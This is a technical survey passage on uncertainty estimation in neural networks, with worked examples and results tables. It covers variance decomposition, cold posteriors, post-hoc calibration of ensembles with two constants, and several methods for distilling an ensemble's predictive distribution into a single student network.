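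A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. How much the networks disagree depends partly on settings that practitioners usually choose without considering this effect. *JUCAL* lists the batch size, the learning rate, the weight penalty, and whether each network is trained on all the data or a random resample. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that dropout and ensembles also sample from distributions other than the true posterior, and that using few samples adds further error.

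### Splitting the variance

Suppose a network with weights $\theta$ predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$. For that network, the expected value of $y^2$ is $v + \mu^2$. Averaging over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}[v + \mu^2] - (\mathbb{E}[\mu])^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[v]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

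For example, if three networks predict means of 2, 4 and 3 and variances of 1, 1.5 and 0.5, the overall mean is 3. The epistemic part is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67$, the aleatoric part is $(1 + 1.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1.0$, and the total is 1.67. Dividing by the number of networks, as Kendall and Gal do, underestimates the epistemic part on average when there are few networks. With three networks, the estimate is on average two thirds of the variance that unlimited sampling would give. Dividing by 2 instead would make the epistemic part 1.0 in this example. With 50 dropout runs, the average shortfall is 2%.

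The split is exact for the mixture of predictions, but its terms need not match the true uncertainties. A variance head's estimate also includes the error in its own network's mean. Suppose the true mean in the example is 3, the true noise variance is 1, and each head has correctly learned the expected squared error of its own network. The heads output 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67, and the total becomes 2.33. But the ensemble's mean is exactly right, so its expected squared error is 1. The total counts the networks' individual errors twice, once in each term. An error that all the networks share, however, adds nothing to their disagreement and appears only as noise.

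For classification, the entropy decomposition does the same job, with each network's probability vector as one candidate.

### Kendall and Gal's experiments

Kendall and Gal combined Monte Carlo dropout with learned noise in 2017. They used DenseNet, an image network, with a dropout probability of 0.2 after each convolutional layer, and drew 50 samples per prediction. For depth estimation they used Make3D, which has 400 training and 134 test photographs with laser-scanned depths. They trained on a quarter, half or all of the data to check whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty behaved as defined. They also tested some of the networks on NYUv2, which contains indoor scenes.

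| Training data | Test data | Root-mean-square error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

With four times as much data, the epistemic variance fell by almost two thirds while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. On the indoor scenes, only the epistemic variance rose. This is the expected pattern, but Kendall and Gal had no independent measurement of the noise, so they could not check whether the stable aleatoric estimate was accurate. With all the data, the mean squared error was about 15, which is far more than the variances' sum of 3.3 if they are in the same units.

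The results for labelling street scenes pixel by pixel were less consistent. The aleatoric entropy was 0.106 with a quarter of the training images, 0.156 with half and 0.111 with all of them. For the network trained on all the images, it more than doubled to 0.264 on indoor photographs, which is hard to reconcile with Kendall and Gal's conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on inputs unlike the training data. The epistemic measure was still a better indicator of unfamiliar inputs, since it rose almost ninefold. A network trained only on street classes has no correct label for a sofa, so its entropy there does not measure real ambiguity in the labels.

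Kendall and Gal also trained networks with only one of the two uncertainties and found that both ranked pixels by reliability in much the same way. They suggest that when one uncertainty is left out, the other compensates for it. Modelling uncertainty had a mixed effect on accuracy. On Make3D, learned noise reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, and dropout sampling alone reduced it to 0.162. Using both gave 0.149 again, but raised the root-mean-square error from 3.92 to 4.08.

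### Cold posteriors

In theory, averaging over the posterior gives the best possible predictions on average if the prior and the likelihood are correct. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that real networks often do better with a deliberately sharpened posterior,

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \left(p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\right)^{1/T} .$$

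A temperature of $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which counts each training example $1/T$ times and also rescales the prior. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 improved both accuracy and NLL, and even $T = 0.0001$ beat the single network. For classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

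Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampling, which passed their diagnostic tests and agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small synthetic problems. Changing the width of the prior did not remove the effect, but they still suspected the prior because networks drawn from it tend to give the same few classes high probability for every image. They doubted that the likelihood was the cause because it works well in ordinary training.

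Other researchers do blame the assumptions about label noise. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors greatly overestimate the noise in benchmarks with high-quality labels. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, illustrate the problem with a Dirichlet distribution. Suppose that before seeing an image's label, all probability vectors over $K$ classes are equally plausible, so every concentration is 1. Observing one label raises the concentration of that class to 2, and its expected probability becomes

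$$\frac{2}{K + 1} .$$

With 100 classes this is only 2%, even for a training image whose label is certainly correct. The calculation is an illustration, because a prior over weights does not make all probability vectors equally plausible. Cooling the likelihood raises the concentration to $1 + 1/T$ instead, and the expected probability becomes

$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{K + 1/T} ,$$

which is 50.5% for $T = 0.01$. Kapoor and colleagues get the same result without cooling by starting every concentration at 0.01 instead of 1. Their "noisy Dirichlet" model thus includes an explicit setting for label noise, as a variance does in regression. On CIFAR-10, the standard likelihood worked best at $T = 0.001$, while the noisy Dirichlet model worked about equally well at all temperatures, including 1.

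Benchmark labels may be unusually clean because curators filter out ambiguous examples. ImageNet, for example, includes an image only if several labellers agreed on its class. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) models this with $S$ independent labellers who must be unanimous. If each chooses class $y$ with probability $p_y$, they all choose it with probability $p_y^S$, which is the likelihood cooled to $T = 1/S$. Three labellers would agree on the blurred photograph of the wolf or dog only 28% of the time ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$), so the curators would usually discard it. The images that remain are less ambiguous than a standard likelihood assumes.

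Aitchison tested this on galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Cooling changed the test error and log-likelihood by a factor of about three with the images on which volunteers agreed most, but by only about 20% with randomly chosen images. Adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels removed the benefit of cooling and eventually reversed it. Training on the 50 or so labels per image in CIFAR-10H also removed most of the benefit, but this is weaker evidence because, as Aitchison acknowledges, using 50 labels strengthens the likelihood in much the same way as cooling.

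Another possible explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, the common practice of training a network on altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped ones. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used no augmentation and found that the ordinary posterior beat both single networks and deep ensembles in accuracy and log-likelihood. It also reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, and the effect disappeared.

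Kapoor and colleagues show how augmentation can create the effect. If there are $K$ possible copies $t_j(x)$ of an image, the usual sampling procedure gives that image the likelihood

$$\prod_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid t_j(x), \theta)^{1/K} .$$

The exponent weakens the evidence from each copy, so the model behaves as if the labels were noisier. Setting $T = 1/K$ cancels the exponent but can make the model overconfident, because it treats the copies as independently labelled images when they all share one label.

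Augmentation does not fully explain why cooling helps. Wenzel and colleagues found that it helped on the film reviews, where their likelihood was free of such techniques, while the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study found $T = 1$ best for the same type of network. The two studies used different samplers and priors, with prior variances of 1 and 1/40 respectively. Noci and Roth (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced the benefit from cooling separately with artificial curation, augmentation and bad priors, but did not find it in a real curated dataset. They do not expect a single cause or a simple fix.

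The question remains open. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that Bayesian agents learning to play simple games perform better at lower temperatures. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a possible sign of a misspecified model.

The prior also affects the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A wide prior favours networks that make very confident predictions. For some CIFAR-10 test images, some of the networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave the true class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. The average of their predictions can still be well calibrated, but almost all of the uncertainty would count as epistemic under the entropy decomposition, even for an image that people find ambiguous.

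### Training a variance network and a Bayesian network in turn

In regression the noise level can be learned, but learning it together with a posterior over weights is difficult. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, divide the work between separate networks:

1. Train a network to predict the mean, assuming constant noise.
2. Freeze the mean and train a second network to predict the noise variance from the squared errors.
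3. Freeze the variance and train a Bayesian network for the mean, using the predicted variance in its likelihood. The average of the sampled networks is the new mean, and their spread is the epistemic uncertainty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new mean if necessary, and keep the round under which the training data are most probable. Two rounds were enough on every dataset they tried.

The third step down-weights noisy points, as joint training does, but each point's weight stays fixed while the mean is being fitted. There is only one variance network, so all members of the Bayesian network share the same noise estimate.

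The second step uses a Gamma distribution, because the square of a Gaussian error with variance $\sigma^2$ follows a Gamma distribution with shape $1/2$ and mean $\sigma^2$. The variance network outputs a shape $\alpha$ and a rate $\lambda$, and its loss for a squared error $r$ is

$$L = \log \Gamma(\alpha) - \alpha \log \lambda - (\alpha - 1)\log r + \lambda r ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The predicted variance is the mean of this distribution, $\alpha/\lambda$. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $r - \alpha/\lambda$, which averages zero when the predicted variance equals the expected squared error. This is the same target as in the Gaussian NLL. In fact, fixing $\alpha$ at $1/2$ and writing $\lambda = 1/(2v)$ turns the loss into the Gaussian NLL, apart from terms that do not depend on $v$. With unlimited data and truly Gaussian noise the two losses would give the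 same answer, so any advantage must come from easier training or from the freedom to vary the shape.

Yi and Bessa tested the method on simulations of materials that deform permanently, where they could set a known noise level. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true noise distributions, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The table compares three losses for the second step, with everything else the same.

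| Loss for the variance network | Distance, 50 training sequences | Distance, 1,000 training sequences |
|---|---|---|
| β-NLL (β = 0.5) | 0.0426 | 0.0104 |
| Natural parameters | 0.0361 | 0.0099 |
| Gamma | 0.0210 | 0.0067 |

The Gamma loss was clearly best within this procedure. However, an ordinary network trained jointly with β-NLL estimated the noise about as well as the complete method, though the complete method predicted the mean more accurately and also estimated epistemic uncertainty. Networks that learned the noise and a posterior together overestimated the noise and needed more data to reach similar coverage.

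The second test used APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs, each with several people's guesses of the subject's age. The method's distance from the true noise distribution was 13.5, compared with 18.6 for β-NLL and 20.4 for joint Bayesian training. However, its intervals had a coverage of only 55% instead of the intended 95%.

Yi and Bessa acknowledge that the mean's errors still affect the noise estimate when the steps are separated. The variance network learns from the same examples as the mean network, so a mean network that memorises its labels can still cause variance collapse. When they tested the method on images that differed systematically from the training data, the epistemic uncertainty rose as it should, but so did the aleatoric uncertainty.

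The extra training is practical for small networks. On the materials data with 1,000 sequences, one round took 230 seconds and two took 378 seconds, compared with about 100 seconds for joint Bayesian training using the same sampler.

### Calibrating the two parts after training

An ensemble can overestimate one kind of uncertainty and underestimate the other. For example, strong weight penalties tend to make each member's predictions too uncertain, which raises the aleatoric estimate, and to make the members too similar, which lowers the epistemic estimate. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits of the averaged prediction by a constant. This makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident, so it cannot correct opposite errors in the two estimates.

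*JUCAL* uses two constants. If $f_m(x)$ are the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ is their average over the $M$ members, the calibrated prediction is

$$\bar p(x) = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\left(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\right)}{c_1}\right) .$$

Lowering $c_1$ makes each member more confident, while raising $c_2$ pushes the members further apart without changing their average logits. A grid search selects the pair of values with the lowest NLL on held-out data. It needs only the members' outputs and takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

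Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies animals as wolves or dogs. For one photograph, both give "wolf" a logit 1 higher than "dog". For another, the differences are 3 and −1, which also average 1. The table gives the ensemble's probability of "wolf".

| Calibration | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Temperature scaling by 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| JUCAL, $c_1 = 0.5$, $c_2 = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.56 |
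| JUCAL, $c_1 = 0.5$, $c_2 = 2$ | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three corrections make the first prediction more confident. For the second, where the networks' outputs conflict, temperature scaling also increases confidence, while JUCAL moves the prediction towards even odds.

*JUCAL* reports tests on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. The ensembles contained 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models with between 17 million and 770 million parameters. Calibration with two constants reduced the NLL of the 50-model ensembles on all 12 datasets. On most of them, five models with JUCAL also did better than 50 with temperature scaling, using about a tenth of the compute for prediction. Compressing an ensemble into a single network can reduce this compute further.

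The two constants correspond only imperfectly to the two uncertainties. In the example, $c_2$ is intended for epistemic uncertainty, but raising it from 1 to 2 with $c_1 = 1$ makes both networks more certain about the second photograph. The aleatoric estimate, which is the average entropy of their outputs, therefore falls from 0.56 to 0.17 bits. Held-out labels cannot directly reveal such an error, because the NLL depends only on the averaged probabilities and not on how the members produce them.

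There is some indirect evidence that the split is reasonable. When the training data grew tenfold, the epistemic estimate of the 50-model ensembles fell on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. The experiments used fairly large calibration sets, so it is less clear how well the two constants can be chosen when held-out data is scarce.

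## Distilling an ensemble's distribution into one network

An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times as much computation per prediction as a single network. Distillation reduces this computation by training one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the ensemble, its teacher. Usually the student learns only the ensemble's average prediction. In distribution distillation, it also learns how widely the members' predictions spread, so one network can estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

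### What the average leaves out

For classification, ordinary distillation minimises the KL divergence from the ensemble's average probability vector $\bar\pi(x)$ to the student's output $q(x)$. This loss depends on the members only through their average, so the student learns to output (0.5, 0.5) whether two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) or both output (0.5, 0.5). About half of the uncertainty in the first case is disagreement between the members, while all of it in the second case is aleatoric.

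Regression has the same problem. Suppose three networks predict noise variances that average 1.0 and means that have a variance of 0.67. A student that outputs one Gaussian, trained to minimise the average KL divergence from the networks' Gaussians to its own, learns a variance of 1.67. A user would read all of that variance as noise.

### Training on every member's prediction

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, proposed a student that outputs a Dirichlet distribution. Their procedure has four steps:

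1. Run all $M$ members of a trained ensemble on each training input and store their probability vectors $\pi^{(1)}, \dots, \pi^{(M)}$. The inputs and these vectors form the transfer set.
2. Give the student one output $z_k$ per class and set the concentrations to $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$.
3. Minimise the NLL of the stored vectors under the student's Dirichlet,

$$L = \sum_k \log\Gamma(\alpha_k) - \log\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1)\,\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_k^{(m)} .$$

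4. Start training at a high temperature and lower it gradually to 1.

The student's average prediction, $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, is the softmax of its outputs. Adding the same number to every output leaves this average unchanged but multiplies all the concentrations by the same factor. The overall level of the outputs, which doesn't affect an ordinary classifier's predictions, therefore encodes how closely the ensemble members agree.

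On training images, most members give almost all the probability to the same class, but an untrained student's Dirichlet has little density near such extreme probability vectors. The temperature $T$ reduces this mismatch. Dividing the members' logits by $T$ makes their predictions less extreme and more alike, and dividing the student's outputs by $T$ spreads its Dirichlet more evenly. Malinin and colleagues found this essential for image data. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) later trained the same kind of student on CIFAR-10. It reached 91.1% accuracy with the original training procedure, which includes gradually lowering the temperature and a special learning-rate schedule, but only 74.6% with the settings they used for other students.

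The first test used points from three spiral arms, one per class, with noise that grows towards the ends. The teacher was an ensemble of 100 networks. Its error was 12.37%, compared with 13.21% for an average member and 12.47% for the student. The student reproduced the aleatoric uncertainty where the arms overlap, but its estimates of epistemic uncertainty were too low in some regions far from the training data. Malinin and colleagues corrected this by sampling a ring of distant inputs and adding the ensemble's predictions for them to the transfer set. These extra inputs need no labels, and the student's error rose only to 12.50%.

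On CIFAR-10 they again distilled 100 networks, using CIFAR-100 images as the auxiliary inputs. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Detection is the chance that an image from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, has higher total uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 test image.

| Model | Error | NLL | Calibration error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 8.0% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 91.3% |
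| Ensemble | 6.2% | 0.19 | 1.3% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary distillation | 6.7% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 89.0% |
| Distribution distillation | 7.3% | 0.25 | 1.0% | 91.5% |
| Distribution distillation with auxiliary inputs | 6.9% | 0.24 | 2.2% | 94.4% |

Ordinary distillation is the better choice here if only accuracy matters. The Dirichlet student has to learn more with the same network, and it achieved only slightly more than half of ordinary distillation's gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, the Dirichlet student's error was similar but slightly lower. Its clearest advantage was in detecting unfamiliar images, where it matched the ensemble with the help of auxiliary inputs.

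### What the student inherits from its teacher

The student's loss contains no observed outcomes, so the method assumes that the teacher's noise estimate is right. If the members have memorised their training labels, they predict those labels with near certainty, and the student learns that the training images have almost no aleatoric uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues also note that members usually disagree less on training inputs than on new ones. Both problems are reasons to include held-out inputs in the transfer set. Calibrating the teacher before distillation, for example with the two constants of *JUCAL*, also makes sense because the student will copy any remaining error.

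The transfer inputs also have to cover the cases in which people will use the student, because the loss does not constrain the student's output between or beyond those inputs. The spiral test shows what can happen when the coverage is incomplete.

The method also assumes that the members' predictions are spread roughly like a Dirichlet. For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the Dirichlet with the highest likelihood has concentrations of about 0.65 each. Its average is correct, but its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.62 bits, compared with 0.47 for the members themselves. A perfectly trained student would therefore overstate the noise. Malinin and colleagues likewise found that their students' aleatoric uncertainty on unfamiliar images was higher than the ensemble's. They suggest that the members' predictions may form several clusters or a crescent. Maximum likelihood training heavily penalises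 a student for giving any member's prediction a very low density, so the fitted Dirichlet spreads out to include them all.

### Many classes and the proxy Dirichlet

The Dirichlet likelihood becomes very hard to train with when there are hundreds of classes. The derivative of the loss with respect to output $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \alpha_k\left(\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(\alpha_0) - \frac1M \sum_m \log \pi_k^{(m)}\right).$$

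The distillation loss depends on the logarithms of the members' probabilities, so a fall from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$ for an irrelevant class changes the average logarithm as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.005 for the most likely class.

*Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) analyses a student that starts with every concentration at 1. The teacher gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest evenly among the others. With 1,000 classes, the derivative is 7.5 in size for the main class and 8.6 for each of the other 999. The derivatives for the unlikely classes add up to more than 1,000 times that of the main class, so training concentrates on differences between negligible probabilities. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative is about −1 for the main class and 0.001 for each of the others, so the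 main class has about as much influence as the others combined.

Their repair first summarises the members at each input by a proxy Dirichlet. Its mean is the ensemble's average $\bar\pi$, and its precision, the sum of its concentrations, is

$$\beta_0 = \frac{K - 1}{2\sum_k \bar\pi_k\left(\log \bar\pi_k - \frac1M \sum_m \log \pi_k^{(m)}\right)} .$$

The sum in the denominator is the average KL divergence from $\bar\pi$ to the members, so the precision is higher when the members agree more closely. Suppose two members output (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). Their average is (0.7, 0.3), and the sum is $0.7 \times 0.0103 + 0.3 \times 0.0589 = 0.0249$. With two classes, the precision is $1/(2 \times 0.0249)$, or about 20, which gives concentrations of 14.1 and 6.0. The total uncertainty under this Dirichlet is 0.88 bits, of which 0.85 are aleatoric and 0.03 epistemic, the same as for the two members.

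The student then minimises the reverse KL divergence, from its own Dirichlet to the proxy. The forward divergence, from the proxy to the student, would have the same gradient problem as the likelihood. In the 1,000-class example with a proxy precision of 100,000, the reverse divergence gives the main class a derivative about 1.6 times that of all the other classes combined.

Ryabinin and colleagues also add 1 to every concentration of both the proxy and the student, which makes training more stable. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

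$$\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_k \bar\pi_k \log \pi_k\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the student's Dirichlet. Where the members agree, $\beta_0$ is large and the student has to match their average closely. Where they disagree, the second term pulls it towards the flat Dirichlet.

Adding 1 to the concentrations can distort the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For the conflicting members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the formula gives concentrations of 0.49 each, which become 1.49. The shifted Dirichlet has an aleatoric term of 0.80 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for the members. A student with this shift may still rank inputs correctly by uncertainty, but its uncertainty values can be wrong.

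The repair made it possible to distill an ensemble's distribution on ImageNet, where Ryabinin and colleagues could not get the likelihood loss to converge. Accuracy was 75.9% for a single network, 79.0% for an ensemble of ten, and 77.1% for the student, about the same as for ordinary distillation (77.0%). The student's calibration error was 1.6%, lower than the ensemble's 2.3%.

The student did much worse on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. A measure of disagreement scored these photographs higher than ordinary test images 62.7% of the time for the ensemble but only 53.2% for the student, where chance is 50%. The proxy Dirichlets computed directly from the ensemble reached 62.9%, so the Dirichlet family cannot be the cause. The student had not learned how the ensemble's members disagree on images so different from its transfer set.

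Translation from English to German, with a vocabulary of 40,000 word pieces, gave a similar result. The student detected English sentences with scrambled words almost as well as its ten-network teacher (97.1% against 97.4%), but scored only 60.1% on French input, compared with 73.6% for the teacher.

### Regression and multi-head students

In regression, each member of the teacher outputs a mean and a noise variance, so the student needs a distribution over both. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Prior Networks*, use the Normal-Wishart distribution. For a single outcome it has four parameters, $m$, $\kappa$, $W$ and $\nu$, and describes the members in two stages. The precision $\lambda = 1/v$ of a member's noise follows a Gamma distribution with mean $\nu W$. Given $\lambda$, the member's predicted mean follows a Gaussian centred on $m$ with variance $1/(\kappa\lambda)$.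 If $\nu$ is above 2, the variance splits into

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[v] = \frac{1}{W(\nu - 2)}}_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) = \frac{1}{\kappa\, W(\nu - 2)}}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by $\kappa$. The three networks with an average noise variance of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.67 would correspond to $\kappa = 1.5$. The student is trained to minimise the NLL of every member's mean and precision, and its overall prediction is a Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. This family of distributions assumes that members which predict more noise also tend to have means further from the centre, which may not be true of a real ensemble.

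Temperature also helps here, because the student learns the ensemble's average first and the spread later, as the temperature $T$ falls to 1. The procedure shrinks the distance between each member's mean and the average mean to $2/(T + 1)$ of its true size, and does the same for the variances. At $T = 9$, the student trains on a fifth of the real disagreement.

Multi-head students do not require choosing a family of distributions. In Hydra (2020), the student has one shared body and a separate output head for each member of the teacher. Each head copies its own member, including that member's noise estimate, so the usual entropy or variance decomposition applies. However, heads that share most of their layers may be unable to reproduce the differences between members. Ryabinin and colleagues point out that good performance requires splitting the network at an earlier layer, which makes it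 much larger. With ten members and 1,000 classes, the final layer alone needs 10,000 outputs.

### Teachers trained on different subsets

The student can only learn the kind of disagreement present among the ensemble's members. Members that differ only in their random starting weights all train on the same data, so their spread doesn't directly measure how the predictions would change with a different training sample.

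In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue that epistemic uncertainty only has a clear meaning if it describes the spread of models that some random procedure would produce from the data. An ensemble teacher provides such a spread, while networks that learn a Dirichlet directly from labels have no comparable target. Shen, Ryu and colleagues therefore proposed bootstrap distillation. They draw random subsets of the training data, train one network on each, and distil the networks with the Dirichlet likelihood. They draw each subset without replacement, whereas the classical bootstrap draws with replacement.

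In tests of bootstrap distillation, the student's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, as it should by definition. Another test measured how well the epistemic estimate separated CIFAR-10 images from four other sets of images. The average score was about 95% for bootstrap distillation, 93% for a teacher with different random starts and 88% for a teacher made of dropout samples. The best method without a teacher came close on this task, at 94%. Using more subsets improved detection, especially on CIFAR-100, but each subset requires training another network.

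### Gaussian distillation

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, treat each member of the teacher as a random function. For regression, their model of member $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \mu(x) + \Phi(x) \cdot z_i , \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_q).$$

The student outputs the mean $\mu(x)$ and a vector $\Phi(x)$ of $q$ loadings. Each ensemble member $i$ has a vector $z_i$ of $q$ hidden factors, which are the same for every input. The epistemic variance at $x$ is $\Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x)$, and the covariance between the predictions at two inputs is $\Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x')$. Dirichlet and Normal-Wishart students describe each input separately, so they have no such covariance. The covariance matters for totals over several inputs, which are much less certain if each member is consistently too high or too low than if the errors cancel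 out. For classification, a matrix version of the same model describes the logits.

Park and colleagues fit the student with the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

1. Choose a set of inputs, called design points, and record every member's predictions there.
2. Using the current $\mu$ and $\Phi$, compute the probability distribution of each member's hidden factors given its predictions.
3. Update the student by gradient descent so that the recorded predictions become more likely, averaging over those distributions.
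4. Repeat the last two steps until the fit stops improving.

The algorithm can converge to a poor solution, so a preliminary round estimates the factors directly, with a penalty that keeps them close to a standard Gaussian. After training, one forward pass of the student gives $\mu$ and $\Phi$, and drawing new values of $z$ produces any number of artificial members. Hydra resembles a version of this model in which the factors are fixed weights, one set per member. Park and colleagues argue that averaging over the factors avoids the bias that comes from estimating them along with everything else.

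They also prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the possible error at a new input grows with its distance from the nearest design point. They recommend held-out data from the same distribution as the training set because it should lie close to typical test inputs.

In regression, the method passes on very little information about aleatoric uncertainty. It assumes that each member has a single noise variance for all inputs, fits an inverse-gamma distribution to these variances, and draws from it when making predictions. The student's noise is therefore homoscedastic. Distilling a teacher with variance heads would require a second random function for the log-variance.

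On six small regression datasets, Gaussian distillation had the lowest NLL of the four kinds of student on four datasets and the second lowest on the other two. On the Boston housing data, the teacher's 95% intervals contained 96.1% of outcomes, compared with 92.4% for Gaussian distillation and 90.0% for Hydra. The classification results were less one-sided:

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
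|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 94.2% | 0.15 | 0.9% | 81.4% | 0.72 | 1.4% |
| Hydra | 93.2% | 0.27 | 4.2% | 77.4% | 1.29 | 12.7% |
| Proxy Dirichlet | 90.9% | 0.29 | 2.1% | 67.6% | 1.24 | 7.4% |
| Gaussian distillation | 93.4% | 0.22 | 2.8% | 79.7% | 0.90 | 9.5% |

Park and colleagues write that their method consistently beat the others, but the proxy Dirichlet had a lower calibration error than their method on both datasets. The proxy Dirichlet was also far less accurate, which is surprising given its results on ImageNet. The size of the student may matter, because they compressed their teachers into smaller networks. None of the students came close to the teacher's calibration on CIFAR-100.

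### Credal ensemble distillation

Wang and colleagues train the student to predict an interval of probabilities for each class instead of a second-order distribution. The interval for class $k$ runs from $\underline{p}_k$ to $\overline{p}_k$, the lowest and highest probabilities that the ensemble members give that class. All the probability vectors that fit inside the intervals form a credal set, which does not rank them by plausibility.

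To name a class, the student needs a single vector. Wang and colleagues use the intersection probability, which lies the same fraction $\beta$ of the way up every interval:

$$p^*_k = \underline{p}_k + \beta\left(\overline{p}_k - \underline{p}_k\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1 - \sum_j \underline{p}_j}{\sum_j \left(\overline{p}_j - \underline{p}_j\right)} .$$

Suppose three members output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The lower ends of the three class intervals are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, and the interval lengths are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5. So $\beta = (1 - 0.8)/0.5 = 0.4$, and the intersection probability is (0.68, 0.18, 0.14), close to the ordinary average of (0.70, 0.17, 0.13).

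For $C$ classes, the student has $2C + 1$ outputs: the vector $p^*$, the interval lengths and $\beta$. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's $p^*$ and its own, plus the squared errors of the lengths and of $\beta$. The method computes the intervals from these outputs and clips them to $[0, 1]$.

The highest entropy in the credal set measures total uncertainty, the lowest measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between them measures epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate is therefore the lowest noise level that the intervals allow, and a single unusual member can change it greatly. If four members output (0.5, 0.5) and one outputs (0.99, 0.01), the lowest entropy is 0.08 bits, while the members' average entropy is 0.82 bits.

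Wang and colleagues distilled ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested how well epistemic uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's photographs of house numbers. The credal student's uncertainty separated them 93.6% of the time, compared with 90.9% for a Dirichlet student and 90.0% for the ensemble. The ensemble's score used the entropy decomposition and the credal student's used the width of its entropy range, so the higher result doesn't show that the student captured more information than the ensemble. The student took about a fifth as long as the ensemble to make a prediction.

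The student was poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 6.7%, compared with 1.5% for the ensemble and 6.4% for a single network, although this measure considers only $p^*$ and ignores the intervals. Larger teachers brought no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues leave problems with 100 or 1,000 classes to future work, because most probabilities would then be close to zero, which could make the squared-error terms unstable.

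### Fitting a Dirichlet without a student

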